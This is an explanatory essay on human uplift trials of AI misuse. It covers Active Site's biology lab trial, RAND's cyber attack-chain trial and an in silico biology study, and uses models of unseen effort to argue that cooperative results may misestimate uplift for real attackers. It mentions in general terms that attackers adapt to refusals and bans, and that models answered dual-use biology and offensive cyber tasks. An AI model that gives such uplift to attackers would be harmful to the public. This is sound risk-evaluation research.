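# Why results from cooperative trials may not hold for attackers who misuse AI

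## What a cooperative trial assumes about its participants

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Most are randomised trials, a method long used in medicine and education. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give one group access to AI, and compare the results. Some of these studies concern ordinary work such as programming. Others concern misuse, because AI developers and governments want to know whether a model would help someone, for example, carry out a biological attack or break into a computer network.

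In a misuse study, volunteers stand in for attackers, the real people or groups who try to use AI to cause harm. The volunteers accept the group they are randomly assigned to, follow the rules, and have nothing to gain from defeating the study or the model's safeguards (the refusals, filters, identity checks and account bans that hinder misuse). A trial with participants like these is a cooperative trial. Attackers have their own goals, and the result of a cooperative trial may be too high or too low for them. The reasons are easiest to see in a trial where nobody means any harm.

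### Random assignment and what it measures

In an invented example, a town with 1,000 pupils wants to know whether free tutoring improves their mathematics, and 200 pupils volunteer for a trial. The researchers draw lots to give 100 volunteers a place with a tutor and leave the other 100 to their usual lessons. Each group is an arm of the trial. At the end of term everyone sits the same test. The tutoring arm averages 64 points out of 100, and the other arm 56.

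Economists and statisticians describe what happened in terms of potential outcomes, a framework that Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, set out in detail. Every pupil has two of them: the score with tutoring, Y(1), and the score without it, Y(0). The effect on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0), so a pupil who would score 70 with a tutor and 60 without gains 10 points. Nobody ever sees both scores, since the pupil either has the tutor that term or does not. What researchers can estimate is an average over all N participants, the average treatment effect:

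ATE = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

This is the mean score if everyone had tutoring minus the mean score if no one had it.

Drawing lots is what makes the estimate possible. If the pupils had chosen for themselves, the keener ones would have taken the tutor, and they would have outscored the rest anyway. A draw does not depend on keenness or on any other trait, including traits that nobody thought to record. The untutored 100 therefore show, give or take chance, how the tutored 100 would have done without tutors. The difference of 8 points is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, as long as everyone with a place attends and one pupil's tutoring does not affect another pupil's score. (If tutored pupils explain fractions to their untutored friends, the gap between the arms shrinks.)

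Attendance is rarely complete. Suppose that 20 of the 100 pupils offered a place never turn up and average 40 points, while the 80 who attend average 70. Researchers who analyse everyone as assigned compare the average for all 100, which is 64, with the control group's 56, and still get a difference of 8 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which measures the effect of offering a place.

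Dropping the absentees and comparing only those who complied, which statisticians call a per-protocol analysis, gives 70 − 56 = 14 points, which is too high. The untutored arm also contains about 20 pupils who would have stayed away, and nobody can identify them. If they too average 40, the other 80 in that arm must average 60 to bring the whole arm to 56. The pupils who attended tutoring would therefore have averaged 60 without it, so tutoring gave them 10 points, and the other 4 come from comparing them with an arm that includes would-be absentees. Researchers can get the same figure by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the attendance rate, 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10, provided that an unused place changes nobody's score and no one in the untutored arm gets tutoring. This estimate applies only to pupils who attend when offered a place. The effect tutoring would have had on the absentees is unknown.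 If it would have been zero, the average treatment effect across all 200 pupils is 8 points, and if it would have been 20 points each, the average is 12.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, makes intention-to-treat the primary analysis and the effect on compliers a secondary check. This keeps the comparison fair, but an intention-to-treat figure depends on the trial's attendance rate. Athey and Imbens point to drug trials, where patients may stop taking a drug more readily because nobody has yet established that it works. Once doctors prescribe the drug to the public, people's incentives to take it change, and so does the effect of offering it. In the town, if a scholarship depended on the test and that led 95 of every 100 pupils to attend, the same tutoring could be worth 9.5 points per place instead of 8.

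### People who would never enrol

Researchers group doubts about a trial by type of validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference observed among the people in the study. Random assignment mostly ensures this, though in a trial of mathematics tutoring, pupils who share notes or find a tutor elsewhere can still spoil the comparison. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and measurements match the ideas they stand for. If the tutors drill old test papers, scores can rise without pupils understanding more mathematics. External validity concerns how far a result holds for other people, settings and times.

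The draw does not improve external validity. It determined which of the 200 volunteers got a tutor, but pupils chose whether to volunteer, and 800 did not. Suppose places would raise those 800 pupils' scores by 2 points on average, because most of them dislike extra lessons and would skip them. Offering places to the whole town would then raise scores by an average of (200 × 8 + 800 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 3.2 points. If the 800 were instead the pupils with the most to gain, at 15 points each, the town-wide average would be 13.6 points. The trial result is 8 points in both cases. Repeating the trial with ten times as many volunteers of the same sort would make that estimate more precise but provide no information about the 800.

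Medicine has the same problem. A clinical trial enrols patients as they arrive at a clinic and meet its entry criteria, so they are, according to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a "nonrepresentative convenience sample" of all patients. Trials normally use random assignment but not random sampling. Athey and Imbens add that requiring consent can by itself make a sample unrepresentative, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

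Other kinds of study face the same problem and usually have weaker internal validity, so this is not a reason to prefer them. Researchers can partly address the problem by repeating a trial in several places, or by reweighting the participants so that their recorded characteristics match those of the target population. In the tutoring case, they could look up the 800 pupils' earlier marks and give more weight to volunteers with similar ones. But reweighting requires data about the people outside the trial and some participants who resemble them in whatever matters, and researchers usually have neither for attackers.

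### What human uplift studies are for

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to or use of an AI system affects people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. Uplift is the difference AI makes to success, speed or quality of work. The control group usually keeps some ordinary tools, often an internet connection without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, novices worked either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Paskov and colleagues note that the name "uplift" is a little optimistic, since some studies find no improvement.

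Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies the term to any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's AI institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) divide performance with AI by performance without it. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when success is rare. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 in 100 is a ratio of 5 but a difference of only 4 percentage points, whereas a rise from 40 to 60 in 100 is a ratio of 1.5 and a difference of 20 points. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people a new capability.

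AI developers commission many of the misuse studies themselves. This was still uncommon in July 2025. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Amazon has since run a large study with outside specialists and used the findings to help decide on safeguards and release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Anthropic lists two biology uplift trials in the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Universities, independent institutes and government bodies also run uplift studies.

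Regulation has given the results more weight. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists human uplift studies as an example of an evaluation method. Developers can sign the code voluntarily as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to putting a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict it, withhold it, or add safeguards and assess it again. A developer may therefore release a dangerous model with weak safeguards if the uplift figure is too low for real attackers, or needlessly keep a useful model from the public if the figure is too high.

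### Stand-ins for people nobody can recruit

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run these studies about what goes wrong in them. They had approached 53 experts, and the interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 separate studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants, and most studies recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Seven of the 16 studies aimed, at least in part, to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker.

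For those seven, recruitment is a problem that a larger budget can't solve. A researcher who can't afford to study lawyers can hire law students, and someone with more money can later check the result on lawyers. Nobody can enrol a sample of malicious actors, so researchers use students, working professionals or specialists in the field as proxies. According to Paskov and colleagues, these people differ from attackers in their goals, in what they stand to gain or lose, and in the limits they work under. The value of the uplift estimate therefore depends on how well the design, the incentives and the framing of the task reproduce the behaviour that matters. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners see this gap, but they don't measure its size, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

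Paying participants for success would make their motivation more realistic, but Paskov and colleagues point out that a prize also gives the control group a reason to cheat, and a chatbot is far easier to obtain than an experimental drug. The more the volunteers care about winning, the harder it becomes to keep the control group from using a chatbot, which would spoil the comparison. This is one reason trials tend to stay cooperative.

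To make a study feasible, researchers have to pick one or a few of the routes to a harmful goal, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on the chosen route does not rule it out on the others. Another found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the model version, but then the trial does not reflect real conditions, in which developers keep changing their safeguards and attackers respond.

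*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that researchers need further evidence before applying a result to a setting with different oversight, incentives or levels of risk. Misuse differs from a cooperative trial in all three. Vaccaro and colleagues make the related point that the large body of research on AI in harmless work mostly measures how much a typical user gains on average, while safety decisions depend on the most a determined attacker could gain.

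The assumptions behind the town's trial were acceptable for tutoring. A pupil who tries a little harder outside the study, or takes two terms instead of one, changes the value of tutoring by a few points, and no pupil has a reason to hide from the tutor. In a misuse study, the same assumptions are about how hard attackers try, how long they continue and whether they hide, all of which attackers choose in order to succeed.

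| What a cooperative trial assumes | What an attacker does instead |
|---|---|
| Effort does not depend on the stakes | Works harder, or gives up, according to what success is worth |
| The sample stands for the population | Decides for themselves whether to attempt an attack at all |
| Researchers assign the task and the tools | Picks the route, the model and the partners |
| Time is fixed | Carries on for months, or fails and tries again |
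| The safeguard does not change | Learns from each refusal or ban and adapts, while the developer adapts too |
| Being seen costs nothing | Hides, slows down or avoids a tool that might expose them |

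## How the largest AI misuse trials were run

Three large studies have compared how people perform on misuse-related tasks with and without AI. In one, novices spent a summer in a biology laboratory. In another, people had eight hours to break into computer systems. In the third, people with little or no experience of biology worked through hard biology problems at a desk. All three studies used AI models that were current in 2025. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had to decide when participants could work, whom they could ask for help and which tools they could use.

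### Active Site's laboratory trial

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with almost no lab experience came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to teach themselves molecular biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

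The researchers advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events, and 81% of the people they enrolled were undergraduates. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers also turned away anyone who refused to be randomly assigned or to follow the study's rules, so everyone enrolled had agreed to cooperate.

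Participants first took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked on the same five tasks, which together resembled the stages of building a virus but used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that also listed useless items. Assessors judged whether each sample met the standard without knowing which group it came from.

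People in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, the strongest included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Active Site added GPT-5 when it came out on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the last week of the trial.

Several rules limited what participants could do:

- They worked alone, and only during sessions. The researchers forbade them to study the tasks at home.
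- They could read online forums but not post on them, and Active Site blocked email and messaging apps, so nobody could get advice from another person.
- They used laptops and phones supplied by the study, with software that recorded their activity. Active Site blocked models from other developers, to keep the quality of AI help similar across the arm.

Other conditions favored the participants. They could try each task as often as they liked during the eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so they didn't have to buy or set up anything. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests.

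Participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus "upon completion of the protocol", which in a trial usually means staying to the end. If it meant that here, someone who attended throughout but failed every task would have earned as much as someone who passed them all.

An attacker would have few of these restrictions or comforts. The effect on the uplift estimate is hard to predict because most of the rules applied to both arms. For example, letting people study at home would probably have raised success rates in both. Uplift would grow if people with AI learned more at home than people without it, and shrink if home study let the internet arm catch up.

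Participants mostly followed the rules. On average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions, and 128 of the 153 attended at least 35 sessions. In exit surveys, only four people in the internet arm admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

### What the laboratory results can support

The researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome before the trial began. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it) was 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the rates for each task.

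| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine successes in total are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it. If one more person had succeeded in the AI arm and one fewer in the internet arm, the ratio would have been 1.23.

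The researchers had expected many more successes. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish, a difference that about 75 people per arm would have been enough to detect. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few actual successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

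What the result rules out depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the nine successes puts the largest plausible gain at 6 or 7. Expressed as a ratio, their forecast was 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval. So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make a large share of novices competent in the laboratory, but it is poor evidence about whether they doubled a very small share of competent novices. That small share may matter more for a rare and catastrophic kind of attack.

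AI helped most clearly with growing cells. People in the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer tries. Their success rate was also higher, at 69% against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people with good attendance (80% against 62.5%). Comparing only people who attend can mislead, though here this excluded about the same number from each arm (13 and 12). More importantly, the researchers made several comparisons, including this one, without correcting for the increased chance of a fluke.

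Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The share was higher in the AI arm for 21 of the 22 steps, all but the final step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Still, the lead appeared in all four tasks, which suggests that AI helped people get started and get further even when they did not finish.

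The researchers fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. The data as a whole most likely reflect a modest benefit. However, the researchers turned to this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

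Not all participants used the models well. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out why an experiment had failed. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers compared use with success. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped them.

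The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and provided one of the trial's senior authors. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, so METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from individual releases. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

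### Wrong advice from 2025 models

Some people took the Active Site result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. If so, better chatbots might change little, and the result would hold for some years. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough, in which case the result could be out of date within months.

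In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to find out why. The reanalysis, by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, appeared in November 2026 and concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task in which the AI arm did slightly worse. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer, and then do the work by hand.

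In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI arm requested materials, 56 of them chose the right ones, and 12 completed the task. The other 44 did not necessarily know what to do and fail only at the bench, because many of the 56 had requested a broad selection that happened to include the right items. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last try, and another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. The remaining 29 were in a position to succeed at the bench, and 12 of them did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had been in that position.

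The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose the right materials may have been more careful in everything they did, and those who chose the wrong ones might have failed at the bench anyway. Even so, about half of the people who began this task had made a mistake before their manual skill could matter.

Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of these failures to the models, which had frequently given incorrect advice. The mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they were also much worse at answering badly written questions. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often suggested the wrong materials. Novices can still carry out good advice badly, so only a new trial could show whether they would finish the whole sequence with a 2026 model. But the reanalysis removes much of the support for treating the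 2025 result as a lasting limit on what chatbots can do for beginners.

### RAND's cyber trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people below expert level attack computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI. The models were o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

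The researchers divided people by skill into novices and technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Everyone faced three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which people try to break into practice systems with deliberate weaknesses.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, partly because the samples were small. For example, if 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of them finished, a gain of 18 points would have a 95% interval from about −4 to 40. The difference between the gains for novices and technical participants would be even less certain,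 because it combines the errors in both estimates. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the larger gain for novices as limited evidence, though it fits a pattern from other studies in which AI helps the least skilled people most.

Very few participants completed the harder attack chains in the time available, even with chatbots from 2025. But because completion rates were close to zero in both arms, they can't show whether the chatbots helped a little or not at all.

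Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills, some motivation to carry on, or both. The Active Site participants also got further with AI but did not finish more often. In both trials, counting only completed attacks would have missed much of what AI did. The people in RAND's trial had already agreed to start. Among people who have not, help with the first steps could affect how many begin, which a trial's completion rate cannot show.

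Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. Both also compare only the participants who finished, and random assignment makes the full arms comparable but not these smaller groups. If AI enables some weaker novices to finish slowly, they lower the AI arm's average speed even though AI helped them succeed.

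RAND's trial was cooperative in several ways. The researchers chose the targets and the models, and assigned AI access to half of the participants. Participants had a short time limit of eight hours, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports a later finding that AI agents could solve every challenge in under an hour. Participants also used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves. The practice systems had no defenders trying to notice an intruder and respond, so a clumsy or noisy attempt carried no penalty.

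Active Site removed the safety classifiers for its trial, while in RAND's trial, a model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI. Active Site's trial therefore came closer to measuring what a model could contribute without safeguards. RAND's figures include the effect of any time and progress that participants lost to refusals.

### Biology problems at a desk

The third study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found the clearest gain from AI of the three. It tested novices on eight sets of computer-based (*in silico*) biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to coding tasks. Novices had up to an hour and a half for many questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

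The 57 participants were in two groups. Ten people with non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. Participants with AI could choose from several models, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

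Only the 47 programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. The other ten alternated between the two from one task to the next in a fixed order. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But something a person learned from a model on one question could help them on the next, which they were supposed to answer without AI, and that would make AI look less useful than it was. Ten people are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general, however many questions they answer.

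Overall accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from roughly 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a difference of 12 percentage points. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it.

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. On the eighth, the 13-hour task, they scored 53% and people without AI scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for that task and suspect that this left AI with less to add. If so, how much AI helps depends on what other help people have. An attacker who already has the right paper, or a knowledgeable partner, may gain less from a chatbot than one who starts with a search engine.

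Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On a virology troubleshooting test, for instance, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half for each question on that test, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

The models often did better on their own than with a novice in charge. On one test of laboratory knowledge, models working alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. On another, the scores were 61% and 42%. The most likely explanation is that the novices asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers. About half of them reported being unsure what to think when they compared different models' answers, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

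The one clear exception was a set of questions from a very difficult general exam, on which novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. A few participants had discovered that some of these questions were available in full online, which makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers stopped collecting data on that exam early.

For misuse, the gap between models alone and novices with models matters more than the comparison with experts. The gap shows that an average over ordinary users reflects their skill with AI as well as the AI's ability. Someone who copied out the model's answers would have beaten the average participant on several tests. Active Site's participants may also have left some of the models' ability unused, though the models' own mistakes were part of the problem there. Neither study measured how much novices would have improved with months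 of practice.

Unlike Active Site, these researchers left the models' safeguards on. In written comments, 89.6% of the participants who had AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, since someone can run into a refusal and not think it worth mentioning, and about a quarter of these participants did report a refusal at some point.

The trials relied heavily on participants' honesty. Participants timed themselves, stopped the clock for breaks, and submitted a best guess every 30 minutes, with their confidence in it. Those working without AI had to avoid it everywhere, including in search engines' AI summaries. When some participants found questions from a second test online, the researchers asked them not to look at the answers, which an attacker would have used, and trusted that they complied.

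Participants earned $50 an hour for the coding tasks and $28 an hour for the rest. The researchers logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most of the people doing written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no reward for good performance, and so had little reason to cheat. These workers also had little reason to persist with a hard question, and the rules allowed them to stop early if they judged that they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly guess.

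## Attackers choose how hard to try

Trial participants who are paid by the hour still decide how closely to read a chatbot's answer, whether to check it, and whether to start again after a mistake. Effort here means the time, attention, money and persistence a person chooses to put into a task. Researchers see only part of that effort, and an attacker with a lot to gain may choose differently from a participant.

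### A model of unseen effort

Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg (2010), in *Selective Trials*, work out what unseen effort does to the result of a trial. Their example is a product that makes water safe to drink. Researchers give it to people at random and record who stays healthy. It works only for those who take the trouble to use it, for instance by refusing untreated water away from home, where nobody can check. A person's chance of staying healthy is

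P(success) = q₀ + R × e × τ

The first term, q₀, is the chance of success without the product. τ is 1 for people who receive the product and 0 for everyone else, and e is 1 for people who make the effort and 0 for those who don't. R is how much the product adds when someone uses it properly.

Effort has a cost, c, in the same units as the benefit. People don't know R, so they act on what they expect it to be, Rₜ. Someone who has the product expects to succeed with probability q₀ without effort and q₀ + Rₜ with it, so the effort is worth making only if Rₜ is at least c.

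Let F(c) be the share of people who expect a return below c. The rest, 1 − F(c), make the effort. The success rate is then q₀ + R × (1 − F(c)) in the arm with the product and q₀ in the arm without it, and the difference between them is

measured effect = R × (1 − F(c))

Medical researchers call R the efficacy of a treatment and the measured effect its effectiveness.

Suppose that in a misuse trial, AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 40% for anyone who uses it properly, but only one participant in five thinks the tool is worth the effort. Of 100 participants with AI, 20 have a 40% chance of success and 80 have a 10% chance, so about 16 succeed. About 10 in 100 succeed without AI, so the researchers report an uplift of 6 percentage points. If a group of attackers all made the effort, their uplift would be 30 points.

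A trial where everyone tries hard, using a weak tool that adds 6 points for each person, would give the same result. Recruiting more people would not help researchers tell the two cases apart. In the tutoring trial, they could divide the result by the attendance rate because they knew who had turned up, but they can't make that correction here because they don't know who tried.

Higher stakes can change the result even if the tool stays the same. Chassang and colleagues consider a bonus for success, and the same reasoning applies to an attacker's motives. If success is worth v times as much, people make the effort when v × Rₜ is at least c. A participant who expects AI to add 10 points to their chances, but needs a gain of at least 20 points to justify the effort, won't make it in the trial. They would if success mattered three times as much. If people like this raised the share making the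 effort from one in five to one in two, the measured effect would rise from 6 points to 15.

Attackers can also try less hard than volunteers do. Effort depends on how useful people expect the tool to be. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless may give up after an evening, while a paid participant keeps going because it is their job. Chassang and colleagues point out that low expectations can sustain themselves. If most people think a useful product is worthless, they don't use it properly, so a trial finds little benefit, which gives nobody a reason to try harder.

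The simple version of the model assumes that effort helps only people who have the product. That is reasonable for water treatment, but in AI misuse, someone with only a search engine also does better by working harder, so extra effort can raise success in both arms. The simple version also assumes that the product gives no benefit to people who make no effort. Chassang and colleagues relax this second assumption in another version, where everyone who has the product gets a baseline return and those who use it thoroughly get a further return. If AI adds 5 points with casual use and another 25 with effort, and one person in five makes the effort, the measured effect is 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10 points, while the full effect for someone who makes the effort is 30. Dividing the measured effect by 0.2 to adjust for the share who tried would give 50, which is far too high.

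The worked example also assumes that everyone would gain the same 30 points from trying. But the people who choose to try may be those who gain the most from it, and the other four in five might gain less even if they tried. So the model shows how a trial can miss most of what AI offers a determined user, but not how much any particular trial has missed. Chassang and colleagues propose designs that vary incentives or ask what people would pay for the treatment, to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of effort.

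### Paying people to try harder

Experiments that change only the reward for success show most clearly how much effort matters in practice. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) reports one such experiment, in which tenth-grade students in the United States and Shanghai had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, the test that the OECD uses to compare school systems. PISA has no consequences for the students who take it.

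Just before the test, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group of American students $25 in one-dollar bills. They took back a dollar for every question a student got wrong or left blank. Students in Shanghai received an equivalent sum in Chinese currency. None of them knew about the money in advance, so it could not have affected how they prepared.

The money raised the American students' scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, depending on the statistical adjustments. Without payment they averaged 10.22, according to Gneezy's 2018 registration of the experiment, so the gain was about 13% to 16%. In Shanghai the estimated gain was about a quarter of a question and could easily have been chance. The first experiment included 447 American students but only 280 in Shanghai. The researchers repeated it in Shanghai in 2018, bringing the total there to 656, and the published version (Gneezy, List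 and colleagues, 2019) reached the same conclusion.

The American students' answers suggest that they were working harder. In the second half of the test, where many unpaid students had stopped answering, payment raised the share of questions attempted by 10 percentage points. The share of attempted questions that were answered correctly also rose, by about 4 points, whereas more guessing alone would probably have lowered it.

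Trying harder did not help everyone. Students whose earlier results predicted a score below about 11 attempted more questions when paid, but their scores hardly changed. Gneezy and colleagues think these students may not have understood the material. The students in Shanghai averaged 20.5 out of 25 without payment and were probably already trying hard. They had less room to improve, but the highest-performing school gained the most in the first experiment there, which is evidence that students had not reached the top of the scale.

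So higher stakes may change little in a misuse trial if the volunteers are already doing their best, or if the task is completely beyond them. In the second case, AI could change that by supplying the knowledge they lack. Effort would then improve results more with AI than without it, and a trial of half-hearted volunteers would miss much of the gain from AI. The school experiment involved no such aid, so it can't show whether this happens.

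The test results are also about performance, whereas uplift is the difference in performance between people with AI and people without it. If higher stakes raised performance by the same amount in both groups, uplift would not change. The school experiment led to a similar dispute about comparing groups. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the United States would have ranked 19th in mathematics in 2012 instead of 36th if its students had tried as hard as the paid ones. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that he disagreed with the inference that a lack of payment distorts international comparisons. Low effort biases a comparison only if the groups differ in how hard they try or in how much trying helps them. Random assignment makes a trial's two groups alike at the start, but AI can still change how hard people try or how much trying helps them.

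Extra effort has little time to affect the result of a 25-minute test, but farmers have longer. *Degrees of Randomness in Rerandomization Procedures* (2023) describes a randomised experiment by Burchardi and colleagues on 304 tenant farmers in 237 Ugandan villages. Farmers who could keep 75% of their crop produced 60% more than farmers who kept the usual 50%. An additional payment, without the larger share, did not raise output. Some of the 60% may have come from spending more on the land or taking more risks rather than from working longer hours, but attackers can also spend more and take more risks.

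The contrast between the larger share and the additional payment matters for uplift studies that pay a flat hourly wage, as the desk-based biology study did. The timing of a reward also matters. *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2016), an earlier experiment with low-stakes school tests, found that incentives had a substantial effect when students received the rewards immediately. A bonus at the end of an eight-week trial may therefore be a weaker incentive than its size suggests. An attacker's reward may also be months away, so high stakes alone don't guarantee steady effort.

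### Effort depends on trust in the tool

People who doubt that a tool works have less reason to put effort into using it, even if it works well. *Low-Quality Seeds, Labor Supply, and Economic Returns* (Bulte, Di Falco and colleagues, 2025) studied this among maize farmers in Tanzania, where poor seed is often sold as improved seed. The study varied the quality of the seed and how sure farmers were about which kind they had. According to the University of Geneva's *A credible seed certification system could increase harvests and reduce crop failure*, farmers who knew they had improved seed got bigger harvests and had fewer crop failures. These benefits were significantly smaller among farmers who were unsure, mainly because they divided their labour differently.

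The model of Chassang and colleagues gives the same result. If people think they have the real treatment with probability φ, they make the effort only when φ × Rₜ is at least c. Suppose extra weeding costs a farmer the value of 20 kilos of maize and would add 30 kilos to the harvest if the seed is improved. A farmer who is sure the seed is improved does the weeding, but one who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is ordinary seed doesn't, because the expected gain is only 15 kilos.

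Medical researchers often don't tell patients whether they have received a drug or a placebo, so that both groups have the same expectations. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* points out that this can hide part of a drug's value. The paper's example is an imaginary antidepressant that works by easing social anxiety. Patients benefit from it by having better experiences with other people, so those who stay at home because they doubt they have the drug will benefit less.

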